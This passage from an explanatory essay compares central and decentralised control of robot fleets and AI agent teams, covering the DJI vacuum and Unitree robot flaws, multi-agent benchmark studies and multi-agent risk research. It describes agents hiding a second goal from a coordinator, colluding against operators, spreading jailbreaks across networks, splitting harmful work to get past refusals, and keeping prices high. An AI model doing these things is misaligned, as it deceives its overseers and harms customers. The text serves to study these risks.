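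While a car keeps driving without a connection, nobody can reach it. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car that may drive for five minutes without a connection can cover five kilometres, which will often be enough to leave a ring road. But if the company has just discovered a dangerous software fault and wants to halt the fleet, a disconnected car will drive those five kilometres with the fault. The same trade-off applies to how much of its route a warehouse robot receives in advance, but a robot moving at walking pace can do much less damage.

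More independence also doesn't prevent every shared failure. The cars would still run the same software, so one mistake in the program for pulling over could affect all of them the first time they need it. If 100 cars head for the same few exits at once, they may cause a jam. A company can test for these problems by disconnecting a few cars on quiet roads first, and then larger groups.

Putting a safety driver in every car relies least on the network, and some of the cars in Wuhan had one when they returned in July. A driver can steer a car out of the fast lane even when the network fails, but paying one driver per car removes the main saving of a robotaxi. For ordinary service, it makes more sense to require each car to get out of traffic by itself after losing its connection, and to reserve drivers for new areas and major software changes.

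None of this protects a fleet against orders that arrive over a working connection, whether from a careless engineer or from an intruder on the central server. A car told to stop in a fast lane could pull over first, unless its own sensors detected a danger. It would then stop a minute or two later, in a safer place. That delay could do harm if the order was a response to a real emergency, but in Wuhan it would have spared people like Lu an evening stuck among lorries.

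## The security flaw in DJI's robot vacuums

An intruder can sometimes reach a whole fleet of robots without breaking into the central server. In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a customer of the Chinese drone maker DJI, found that its servers gave him access to about 7,000 other people's robot vacuums in 24 countries. He had only wanted to steer his own vacuum with a PlayStation controller.

Azdoufal's vacuum, a Romo, costs about $2,000 and has a camera and a microphone. DJI advertised that owners could use it to check on their home remotely and talk to family or pets. For these features, the vacuum and the owner's phone exchange messages through DJI's servers. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) explains that an app needs a security token, a digital key that proves who owns the robot. Azdoufal used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work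 out how the official app communicated with the servers. He then used his vacuum's token to connect his own app.

### What he could see and control

Azdoufal said he could drive the vacuums, watch and listen through them, and see floor plans of the homes they cleaned. Their internet addresses also revealed their approximate locations. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes a live demonstration he gave a Verge journalist on 10 February. Within nine minutes, his laptop had listed 6,700 devices and collected over 100,000 messages. Every three seconds, each vacuum reported which rooms it was cleaning, how far it had travelled and what obstacles it had met. Counting DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers, he could reach more than 10,000 devices.

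The journalist wondered whether the AI assistant had made the robots up, so he asked a colleague who had just reviewed a Romo for its serial number. Azdoufal found the robot and could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. Minutes later he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home, which was in another country.

However, he could not drive that vacuum or use its camera and microphone, because DJI had already blocked this access. He did open his own vacuum's video feed without its PIN, then walked into the room and waved at the camera. The demonstration confirmed that he could read strangers' status reports and maps, but the evidence that he could have driven their vacuums is his own account, including a test he says he did with a friend. DJI admitted only a "theoretical potential" for unauthorised access to live video.

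### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication means checking who someone is, and authorisation means deciding what that person is allowed to do. DJI's servers authenticated Azdoufal correctly, since he was a genuine customer with a genuine token. But they didn't check which vacuums he was authorised to reach, so his token also gave him access to other customers' vacuums.

Kumari explains in *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* that the vacuums exchange messages through a central server that has separate channels for different devices. A customer's app should be able to open only the channel of that customer's vacuum, but DJI's server let a customer with one valid token open all of them.

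DJI pointed out that the vacuums had always encrypted their messages to the server, which DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, calls "true and beside the point". Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages in transit, but Azdoufal was connected to the server as a customer and received them in readable form. At the Romo's launch, DJI had also promised a two-step login for first-time use of the camera, which makes it harder to impersonate an owner, but Azdoufal wasn't impersonating one.

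DJI ran separate servers for the US, the EU and China, but he could reach all three from Barcelona. Dividing a fleet into groups would have limited a stoppage like the one in Wuhan, but it limits an intruder only if access to one group doesn't open the others. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, told The Verge that keeping data on a US server also doesn't stop DJI's employees in China from reading it. A company therefore also has to decide which of its staff may look into customers' homes.

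The Romo's security certificates seem to have given little protection. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, a statement published after the repair, lists three that the vacuum held. If it already held them in January, the checks behind them missed a very basic fault. DJI later reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD tried to break into a newer Romo and its app in 2026 and found no serious weaknesses. That is somewhat reassuring, but DJI's summary mentions only the vacuum and the app, and the February fault was on the servers.

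### DJI's repairs

DJI says that it found the fault itself in late January, during a routine review, and that two independent researchers reported it afterwards. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first, and no public evidence settles who did. DJI installed a repair on 8 February but missed some of its servers, and a second update on 10 February covered the rest. About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI sent The Verge a statement saying it had resolved the issue the week before. By the next morning, Azdoufal had lost access to every vacuum, including his own.

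DJI later told The Verge that researchers testing their own devices accounted for nearly all the suspicious activity, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". *Security and Continuous Improvement* doesn't mention those exceptions and says DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. Both statements may be true.

Azdoufal had also reported the missing PIN check and another flaw so serious that The Verge agreed not to describe it. DroneXL reported on 17 February that at least one flaw was still unfixed and that DJI had promised a fix within weeks.

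### Why one mistake was worth so much

The central servers made the flaw quick to fix. DJI protected thousands of vacuums in 24 countries with two updates, and the owners didn't have to do anything. If each owner had needed to install the fix, some vacuums would probably still have the flaw.

But a central server can also let an intruder into many robots through a single flaw. If breaking into one vacuum takes a day, breaking into 7,000 one at a time would take 19 years, whereas a flaw in the server could open them all at once. Even a 1% chance of finding such a flaw would give the intruder, on average, as many vacuums as 70 separate break-ins. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, notes that AI coding tools help people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. In this case the AI coding assistant was helping a man with his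 own vacuum, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July.

Azdoufal reported what he found, but other people have used such access to frighten owners. According to The Verge, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024, used them to chase pets and shouted racist abuse through them.

The manufacturer can misuse the connection too. TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* describes an engineer who noticed that his iLife vacuum was constantly sending data to its maker. When he blocked the data, the company disabled the vacuum remotely. He later got it working again without the company's servers.

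Each Romo cleaned its own home, and the servers only connected it to its owner. The vacuums didn't cooperate or share a task, but one set of servers could reach them all, which created the danger. A skilled intruder could have coordinated thousands of them by sending the same order at the same moment. In Wuhan, anyone could see that the cars had stopped. An intrusion into the vacuums would have been harder to notice, because they keep cleaning while a stranger watches through their cameras.

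In October 2026, DJI (2026) introduced a Local Data Mode for the next model, the Romo 2. After an initial setup over the internet, the vacuum stores its maps and images on the device and can clean without a connection. techAU's *DJI switches on Local Data Mode for ROMO 2* predicts that owners who use the mode won't be able to control the vacuum while they are out.

### A flaw that could spread without a centre

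A robot disconnected from its central server is still unsafe if an intruder can reach it another way. In September 2025, Finisterre and another researcher, Andreas Makris, published a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected two models of robot dog and two models of humanoid. Owners use Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to help connect the robots to Wi-Fi, and someone nearby could use the same link to take complete control. The researchers said an infected robot could then infect others within range without further help from the attacker.

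Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that every robot contained the same secret keys, so anyone who extracted them from one could use them on the rest. This shared weakness didn't depend on a common server, so decentralised control would not have prevented it.

The spread from robot to robot was only a claim until August 2026, when the researcher Olivier Laflamme published a newer attack on Unitree's G1 humanoid and showed how an infected robot could attack another. He tested it on only two robots in one room (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*), so nobody knows how far it would spread in practice.

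TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* argued that the earlier flaw's spread would depend on the robots' settings, on repairs and on how people operate them. To illustrate the effect of repairs with invented numbers, suppose each infected robot infects two others before someone switches it off. Starting from one robot, the tenth round alone adds 1,024 infected robots. If 60% of the robots have the repair, each infected robot infects only 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out after about five robots in total. Installing the repair therefore also protects robots that don't have it.

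Bluetooth's short range would also have kept such an infection from spreading between homes in 24 countries. But the flaw is harder to repair than DJI's was, because Unitree has to get new software onto each robot, and Makris warned that an attacker could stop an infected robot from accepting it. Unitree, which the researchers had first contacted in May, said nine days after the 2025 disclosure that it had finished most of the repairs and would send them out soon.

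Laflamme's attack also used a flaw in central servers. Unitree's servers would unlock a robot's secret key for any customer account without checking whether the customer owned that robot, which is the same authorisation fault as DJI's. Unitree added the check by early August and paid him $5,000. The robot itself had a different fault, which let someone use an important function without the robot checking who they were. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, classifies this as missing authentication. Paganini expects the flaws in the robot's own software to take longer to repair than the one on the servers.

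### Limiting the damage

Separate permissions for each robot would have prevented the DJI incident. With each request, the server would check which robots belong to the account and refuse access to any others. A stolen token would then give access to one vacuum instead of 7,000. Lichtenberg describes the broader principle of "least-privilege access", which means giving each user or program only the access it needs. The server can also raise an alarm if one account requests access to thousands of robots. But permissions on the server don't help if an intruder takes over the server.

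Signed commands can protect against that. The owner's phone holds a private key and uses it to compute a signature for each command. The robot holds a matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to create one. If anyone alters the command or signs it with a different key, the robot rejects it. An intruder on the server could still block commands, but couldn't forge new ones. The signature should also cover the robot's serial number and the time. Otherwise, the intruder could record a genuine command and resend it later or send it to another robot.

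This only works if the private key stays off the server. If DJI's servers had signed commands on behalf of customers, they might well have signed Azdoufal's too. If each owner has a different key pair, taking one robot apart also reveals nothing that gives access to another, unlike with Unitree's shared keys. A warehouse fleet's controller has to sign routes all day, so its key can't be kept on somebody's phone. The operator could still keep a separate key for rare and dangerous orders, such as one that stops every robot, and require two people to approve its use. The second approval would also help against a careless engineer, whose orders would otherwise carry a valid signature.

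Signatures don't stop anyone from watching the video, however. To prevent that, the vacuum would have to encrypt the video so that only the owner's phone could decrypt it. The server would then pass on data it couldn't read.

If all of this fails, a maximum speed or a boundary that no remote command can change still reduces the harm a robot can do. The G1 weighs about 41 kilograms, so it has 82 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second but only about 5 at half a metre per second, because the energy depends on the square of the speed. Laflamme warned that an attacker with full control of a G1 could disable its collision detection. The limits should therefore run on a separate circuit that the robot's main computer can't reprogram.

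The same applies to a physical stop. Libero's *Robot umanoidi cinesi nelle aziende europee* warns that remote tampering could disable a robot's stopping system, so the button should cut power to the motors without going through software. But a humanoid that loses power while standing may fall on whoever pressed the button. It would need a way to sit down or lock its joints first, and that mechanism must also work without the main computer.

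## Software agents with and without a coordinator

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can act as an agent if a program lets it use tools such as web search and passes the results back to it. Developers often assign several agents to one task, with another agent as coordinator to divide the work and combine or check the results. The coordinator has the same role as a robot fleet's central controller, but it is less predictable. Kiva's Job Manager followed rules that engineers had written, while a coordinator agent decides for itself how to divide the task and whether an answer looks right, and can make mistakes in both.

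### Four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with three working agents. If the task were to assess a company merger, the teams would go about it roughly like this:

- Separate agents each do their research alone. A program then joins their answers end to end without comparing them.
- Under a coordinator, one agent might read news about regulators, another the company's filings, and another might estimate the effect on operations. The coordinator reads their reports, can send them back to work for up to five rounds, and writes the answer.
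- In a discussion, the agents have no leader. They exchange findings over three rounds and try to agree.
- In a mixture, a coordinator leads, but the workers can also message each other.

The December 2025 version of the study covered four sets of tasks. A revision in April 2026 added two more, for a total of 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have stronger successors.

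The table gives the average success rates on five of the six sets, leaving out the mixture. Figures marked "about" are calculated from reported percentage changes.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Discussion | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 34.9% | about 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% | about 32% |
| Office chores (calendar, email) | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
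| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |
| Repairing real software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The remaining set was jobs run from a computer's command line. A single agent completed 34.4% of them, separate agents completed 35.0%, and a coordinated team completed 27.8%. This set and the software repairs had just 20 tasks each, so their figures are less certain.

On financial questions, a coordinator nearly doubled the success rate, and every other kind of team did much better than one agent. In Minecraft, every kind of team did much worse than one agent, including the mixture at 34.6%. These differences nearly cancel out in the average over the four original sets, where one agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and a coordinated team 46.3%.

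Financial questions are easy to divide among agents, because one agent can read a company's filings without knowing what another has found in the news. Crafting tasks are harder to divide. A single agent made a diorite wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite onto the grid and crafting the wall. The coordinated team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the agent that did the crafting was useful. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, found a similar pattern when they mapped how the steps of a task depend on each other. Delegation tended to help when a task had largely separate parts with only a few dependencies between them, while a single agent often did better on tightly connected work.

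Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, adding agents brings little benefit or does harm. This rule held up better in their statistical checks than their other findings, but the averages don't fit it neatly. A single agent succeeded on 32 to 35% of the financial, web research and command-line tasks, yet a coordinator helped greatly with finance, made almost no difference to web research and did harm on the command line. Whether a task can be divided seems to predict the benefit of adding agents better than its difficulty does.

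### Better teamwork or more computing

A team may also do better simply because it does more work. Language models process text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and an agent that uses more tokens can reason for longer but costs more. Kim and colleagues state that they gave every arrangement the same budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, but their other figures don't quite fit this. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while three workers under a coordinator could take three steps each in up to five rounds, or 45 in all. The coordinated team also succeeded about as often as the single agent but achieved less than a third as much per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' losses in Minecraft are more striking, but extra computing may explain part of their gain in finance.

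In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled the budget more tightly by giving one agent and several kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens for questions that require linking several facts in sequence. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, a debating team averaged 37.0% and a single agent 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the debating team 38.0%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent came first or was statistically tied with the best team.

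Their explanation is that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the material its sender worked from. Suppose one agent reads a report and sends a colleague a summary. An agent with the full report could work out anything the colleague can, if necessary by writing the same summary first. One agent with all the material can therefore do at least as well as the team, provided it makes full use of it. Real models overlook things in long documents, and Tran and Kiela accept that a well-designed team can then catch up.

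Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies, including Kim and colleagues'. A team beat a single attempt by one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several independent attempts, combined for instance by a majority vote. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. A vote on the answers those five agents had given before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the gain came from having five answers, and the debate lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

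Agents that all have the same documents can't tell each other any new facts. Talking can help more when each agent has different information. For example, if three agents each know one number and must work out whether the sum is odd or even, no two of them can answer without the third. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among the agents, a debating team did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

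Some results favour teams more clearly. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper that covers both sides of this dispute, cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error, which no single agent comes close to doing, by splitting the task into single steps.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* models an agent's risk of failing at a step as depending partly on how much text the agent has to read, which is one reason small, separate steps can help.

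*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven much newer models on 1,514 tasks that involved searching files, databases and the web. Each model did the tasks with and without a team made up of a planner, specialist agents and a verifier that accepts their work or sends it back. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which often answered without looking at the data, scored 23 points higher with the team. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which already looked at the data carefully, scored 5 points lower on average with the team and cost 1.7 times as much.

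The planner helped GPT-5.5 by repeatedly asking for evidence, which the specialists had to supply. Extra computing doesn't explain most of the gain. When the researchers made a single GPT-5.5 agent look at the data first, or use as many model calls as the team, it closed at most 37% of the gap with the team. The single agent ran one action and then repeated the answer it had given before looking at the data.

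### How errors spread

In the agent-scaling study, separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary for Google Research by Kim and Liu (2026), describes this amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result.

In the revised study, Kim and colleagues explain that the 17-fold figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. It can't mean that separate agents failed 17 times as often, because on the four original sets of tasks, one agent failed 53.4% of the time and separate agents 63.0%, about 1.2 times as often. Kim and colleagues put the amplification in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

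The breakdown by type of error is easier to interpret. Separate agents forgot facts they had already established at a rate of 24.1%, about the same as one agent at its worst. The rate fell to 11.2% in a discussion and 8.3% under a coordinator. Communication introduced new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred at a rate of 1.8% under a coordinator, 3.2% in a discussion and 12.4% in the mixture, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

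*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes a method that uses individual agents' responses to predict how far one agent's error will spread. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation between predicted and actual spread ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, so the method works much better in some areas than in others.

### A worked example of checking

Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, and each independently gets its part wrong 5% of the time. The chance that all ten parts are right is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%, so about 40% of jobs contain at least one error. If a coordinator catches and corrects four out of five errors, each part is wrong only 1% of the time, and the share of jobs with an error falls to about 10%.

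But the coordinator also writes the instructions. If it misunderstands the job, all ten agents may follow their instructions correctly and still do the wrong thing. In the table, this is assumed to happen in 5% of jobs, and the instructions are assumed to be always right when there is no coordinator.

| | No coordinator | Coordinator whose instructions are always right | Coordinator whose instructions are wrong in 5% of jobs |
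|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs with at least one error | 40% | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong parts per 100 jobs | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Jobs with all ten parts wrong | Practically none | Practically none | 5% |

The fallible coordinator produces far more flawless jobs than the team without one, but also more wrong parts in total. It reduces the number of wrong parts only if its instructions are wrong in fewer than about 4% of jobs. Even a perfect check of the workers' results against those instructions would leave 50 wrong parts per 100 jobs. If a person or another agent reviewed the instructions before the coordinator sent them and caught four in five mistakes, the number would fall to 20, so a developer with limited time should check the instructions first.

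Assuming that a checker catches four errors in five is also optimistic. In Kim and colleagues' study, arrangements with some form of checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. At that rate, 33% of the jobs in the example would still contain an error. Sourati and colleagues found that the verifier had approved 87% of the strongest models' wrong answers. It may have caught more than 13% of all errors, since some answers it sent back may have been corrected.

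A verifier can also reject good work. Working alone, GPT-6 Astra took four calls to correctly answer whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. In the team, the verifier rejected a table because it was labeled "Fraud and Other", and after 41 calls the team reported that nobody could determine the answer.

The example also assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If all ten run on the same model, they may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and a coordinator built on that model may misread it too. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system in which five agents vote on each step and eight more join if the five disagree too much. Voting removed random errors but couldn't correct a mistake that all the agents shared.

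### Language models as planners for robot teams

*Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen et al., 2023) compared four similar arrangements for robots on simulated tasks, mostly related to warehouses. In one, a single model planned for all the robots. In another, each robot had its own model and discussed the plan with the others. The remaining two combined a central model with local ones.

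The hybrids did best and coped best with larger teams. Robots that only talked among themselves did worst. On one task they succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a hybrid, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025). *COHERENT* (2024) points out that the text each model has to read in these conversations grows with every robot and every round, and that models handle long texts poorly. The usual argument that decentralised control suits large groups relies on each robot communicating with only a few neighbours.

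*COHERENT* uses a central model to divide the work among different kinds of robot. In one of its failed runs, all the robots stood idle because the central model had misjudged how far the work had progressed. *DynaHMRC*, from June 2026, uses a decentralised design in which each robot plans from its own view and the team coordinates only occasionally. It reports generally better results than COHERENT's.

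The result doesn't really contradict Chen and colleagues, because occasional team-level coordination is closer to their hybrids than to robots that discuss every decision. It also comes from researchers who compared their own system with an older rival. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) found central planning more efficient for two vehicles in driving-simulator tests from October 2026, though the gap narrowed as the tasks became harder.

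In those tests, models that received the map as coordinates also sometimes planned routes through points that were off the map. Giving them a list of which points were next to each other worked more reliably. *FLEET* (2025) describes other weaknesses of language-model planners, such as doing steps in the wrong order and recovering poorly when part of a plan fails. Its system uses the language model to work out the tasks and how well each robot suits them. A conventional scheduling program then sets the timetable, trying to finish the whole job as early as possible. This division seems sensible, since ordinary software can check a timetable exactly but can't interpret a loosely worded request.

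### Agents that pursue something else

The agent-scaling study involved no robots and at most nine agents at a time. It didn't test what happens if the coordinator fails, just as Jamshidpey and colleagues' simulation didn't test the loss of the controller. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), a study of language-model robot teams, argues that researchers need to compare central and decentralised coordination when networks degrade and agents drop out.

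The most important gap in these experiments is that they measured how well agents completed the assigned task and treated their errors as honest mistakes. An agent pursuing another goal could complete its part correctly while also copying a password. A coordinator that checked only the finished part would approve the work, and the experiment would count the task as a success.

A coordinator may catch four random errors in five, but an agent trying to avoid detection can choose the kind of action that the coordinator usually misses. If the coordinator had a goal other than its assigned one, it could spread that goal to all ten workers through its instructions. Discussion lets agents correct each other, but they could use the same messages to collude against their operators' wishes.

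Researchers could test this by secretly giving one agent in each kind of team a second, harmless goal, such as saving a particular file where it has no permission to write. They could then record how often the coordinator, the other agents or a person noticed, and how much of the team had joined in by then. They would need to repeat the test with the hidden goal given to the coordinator, because a team that relies on the coordinator to catch misconduct may have no other way to detect it.

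## The Cooperative AI Foundation's account of multi-agent risk

Companies usually test an AI agent by itself before release. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this isn't enough, because agents that are safe alone can cause harm together. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems and people, published the report in February 2025. Its 44 authors came from universities and from companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse every claim.

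Lewis Hammond made the argument in a talk, also called *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, while he was still working on the report. He argued that large numbers of advanced agents will soon interact, sometimes with high stakes, that the risks differ in kind from those of a single agent, and that too few people are working on them. The report treats automated warehouses as an exception because their operators control them tightly. Its main concern is agents that belong to different people or have much more freedom than a robot carrying shelves.

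### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to work together. In one of the report's own experiments, two language models controlled cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers had trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in two.

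In a conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Hammond and colleagues cite a test by Piatti and colleagues in which agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gained by taking more, but they destroyed the resource if they all did so. The best of 15 language models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

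Collusion is cooperation that harms others or that the agents' operators didn't want. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusted prices automatically. Profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all areas with more than one station. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the software, though much simpler than today's AI agents, learned to keep prices high.

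Miscoordination should become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its owner's interests at other people's expense.

### Seven risk factors

The report lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Five of them need only a short explanation:

- Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something that another doesn't. A buyer who can't check a used car may refuse a fair price, and a seller may exploit the buyer's ignorance.
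- Selection pressures favour some kinds of conduct over others. If developers keep the agents that beat their rivals, they may end up with aggressive ones.
- Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep reacting to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million.
- Problems of commitment and trust keep agents from making deals that would benefit both sides. But an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat.
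- Multi-agent security covers attacks by groups of agents and attacks that spread between them.

The other two, network effects and emergent agency, matter most for the cases here.

### Network effects

Network effects come from how agents are connected. A small change in one agent can have large effects elsewhere, and testing that agent alone may not reveal them.

Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early language model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered the same ten factual questions about each article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing 6% of the remaining correct answers each time would produce that fall, and an editor who checked only one rewrite might accept a loss that small. Errors can also build up in teams of agents with assigned tasks, but they could build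 up without anyone forming a team, for example among websites that copy from each other.

Harmful instructions can travel the same way. In a simulation by Gu and colleagues, one manipulated image spread through a network of up to a million agents and made them ignore their safety rules. The number of steps this took grew with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of infected agents doubles every round, for example, a thousand agents take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty. Operators therefore have little more time to notice such an attack in a huge network than in a small one.

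Many agents also run on the same few models, so one weakness can cause many of them to fail, even if they never communicate. The Unitree robots similarly all had the same secret keys before anyone connected them.

### Emergent agency

Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has.

In 2024, Jones and colleagues demonstrated an emergent ability with two language models. One was highly capable but refused harmful requests, and the other was weaker but had fewer safeguards. Each model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. When the researchers split the work and gave the capable model the difficult but innocent-looking parts, the pair succeeded in 43% of attempts. However, the harmful goal came from the person dividing the work, not from the models.

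An emergent goal is harder to define. Hammond and colleagues say that a group has a goal if assuming one helps to predict its behaviour, even if the group has no mind. In their termite example, no single termite plans a mound, but an observer can predict what the colony will do by assuming that it is trying to build one. In their hypothetical AI example, moderation programs on a social network steadily shift users' political views, although each program only removes unwanted posts or tries to keep people reading.

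This standard is rather loose, since almost any regular outcome can look like a goal afterwards. A stricter test is to disturb the group. If someone damages the mound and the termites rebuild it, observers could have predicted this new behavior from the assumed goal. Researchers could likewise block the usual way a group of agents reaches an outcome and see whether it finds another.

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no group of advanced agents with a goal of its own, and they called their discussion speculative. Researchers have had a real case of unapproved cooperation to study since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

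### Two shops that each pass a safety test

A small example shows how two acceptable rules can combine badly. Two shops sell similar products that cost them $1 each. The formula for their sales comes from Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*:

units sold by shop A = 100 × a / (a + b + 1)

Here a is e raised to the power of (2 − A's price) / 0.25, and b is the same for shop B. The 1 represents customers who buy from neither. If the shops compete without considering future rounds, each ends up charging about $1.47. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.92. The table gives each shop's profit per round.

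| | B charges $1.92 | B charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $1.92 | A earns $33.75, B earns $33.75 | A earns $11.80, B earns $36.60 |
| A charges $1.47 | A earns $36.60, B earns $11.80 | A earns $22.20, B earns $22.20 |

Suppose each shop's agent opens at $1.92 and then charges whatever the other shop charged in the previous round. A tester puts one agent against a rival that always charges $1.47. The agent drops to $1.47 in the second round and stays there. It passes the test because it never sends a message and it competes on price when a rival undercuts it.

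When both shops use this agent, they start at $1.92 and never change their price. Customers pay 31% more than under competition and buy 22% less, while each shop earns about 50% more. Neither shop has a good reason to lower its price. If A cut its price to $1.47, it would gain less than $3 in that round, but once B matched the cut, both would earn $11.55 a round less than before.

The pair does harm but fails the termite test. If A charges $1.47 once by mistake, B copies that price in the next round while A copies B's $1.92. They then swap prices every round and never return to both charging $1.92. A group can therefore do harm without anything like a goal, and a search for emergent goals would miss such harm.

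### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues put language models in this market. Each agent got the prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and its notes from the previous round. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or revealing that its rival was a computer. The agents could influence each other only through their prices.

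The first experiments used GPT-4. In a market without rivals, it found the most profitable price in all three runs. The researchers then ran two sets of 21 games between two agents, with each game lasting 300 rounds. In one set, the instructions stressed long-run profit. In the other, they added that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level in both sets, but they were higher in the first, where profits came close to those of a monopoly.

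In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, which was OpenAI's flagship model at the time. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds, on the same scale as the two-shop example.

| Agents | Average price | Average profit per shop |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | $1.47 | $22.29 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | $1.69 | $28.62 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profits | $1.69 | $28.25 |
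| GPT-5.2, told to focus on long-run profit | $1.79 | $27.19 |
| Single owner of both shops | $1.92 | $33.75 |

Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits made no noticeable difference, though it should have made the model more likely to undercut its rival. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future at all may have led the agents to take it into account more.

To find the cause, they reset the games to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 such changes, prices rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about the same amount. Fear of a price war therefore seems to explain part of the gap, but 4 cents is far too little to explain all of it.

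The GPT-4 agents also responded to each other's price changes. According to the equation Fish and colleagues fitted to the first version, after one shop cuts its price by 10 cents, its own price is still about 5 cents lower in the next round and its rival's is about 1 cent lower. Both prices then drift back up. This resembles the termites' behavior more than the price-matching rule did, because the pair returns to high prices after a disturbance. But a 1-cent reaction is a mild punishment, and the equation explains only about a fifth of the variation in prices.

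High prices aren't always a sign of skilful collusion either. Some GPT-4 agents charged more than a single owner of both shops would, which lowers even the shops' own profits. The market was also simple, with two sellers and fixed costs. However, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a similar result in a different kind of market, where agents decided how much of several goods to sell and divided the market between them.

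Older pricing programs could also learn to keep prices high, but only after long training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that a language model needs no special training for a market and takes instructions in ordinary language, which means many more businesses could use one.

### Larger groups

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. Some teams acted as a consultancy advising businesses, and others as a software company. "Aligned" means that the agents followed the ethical rules their developers had trained them on.

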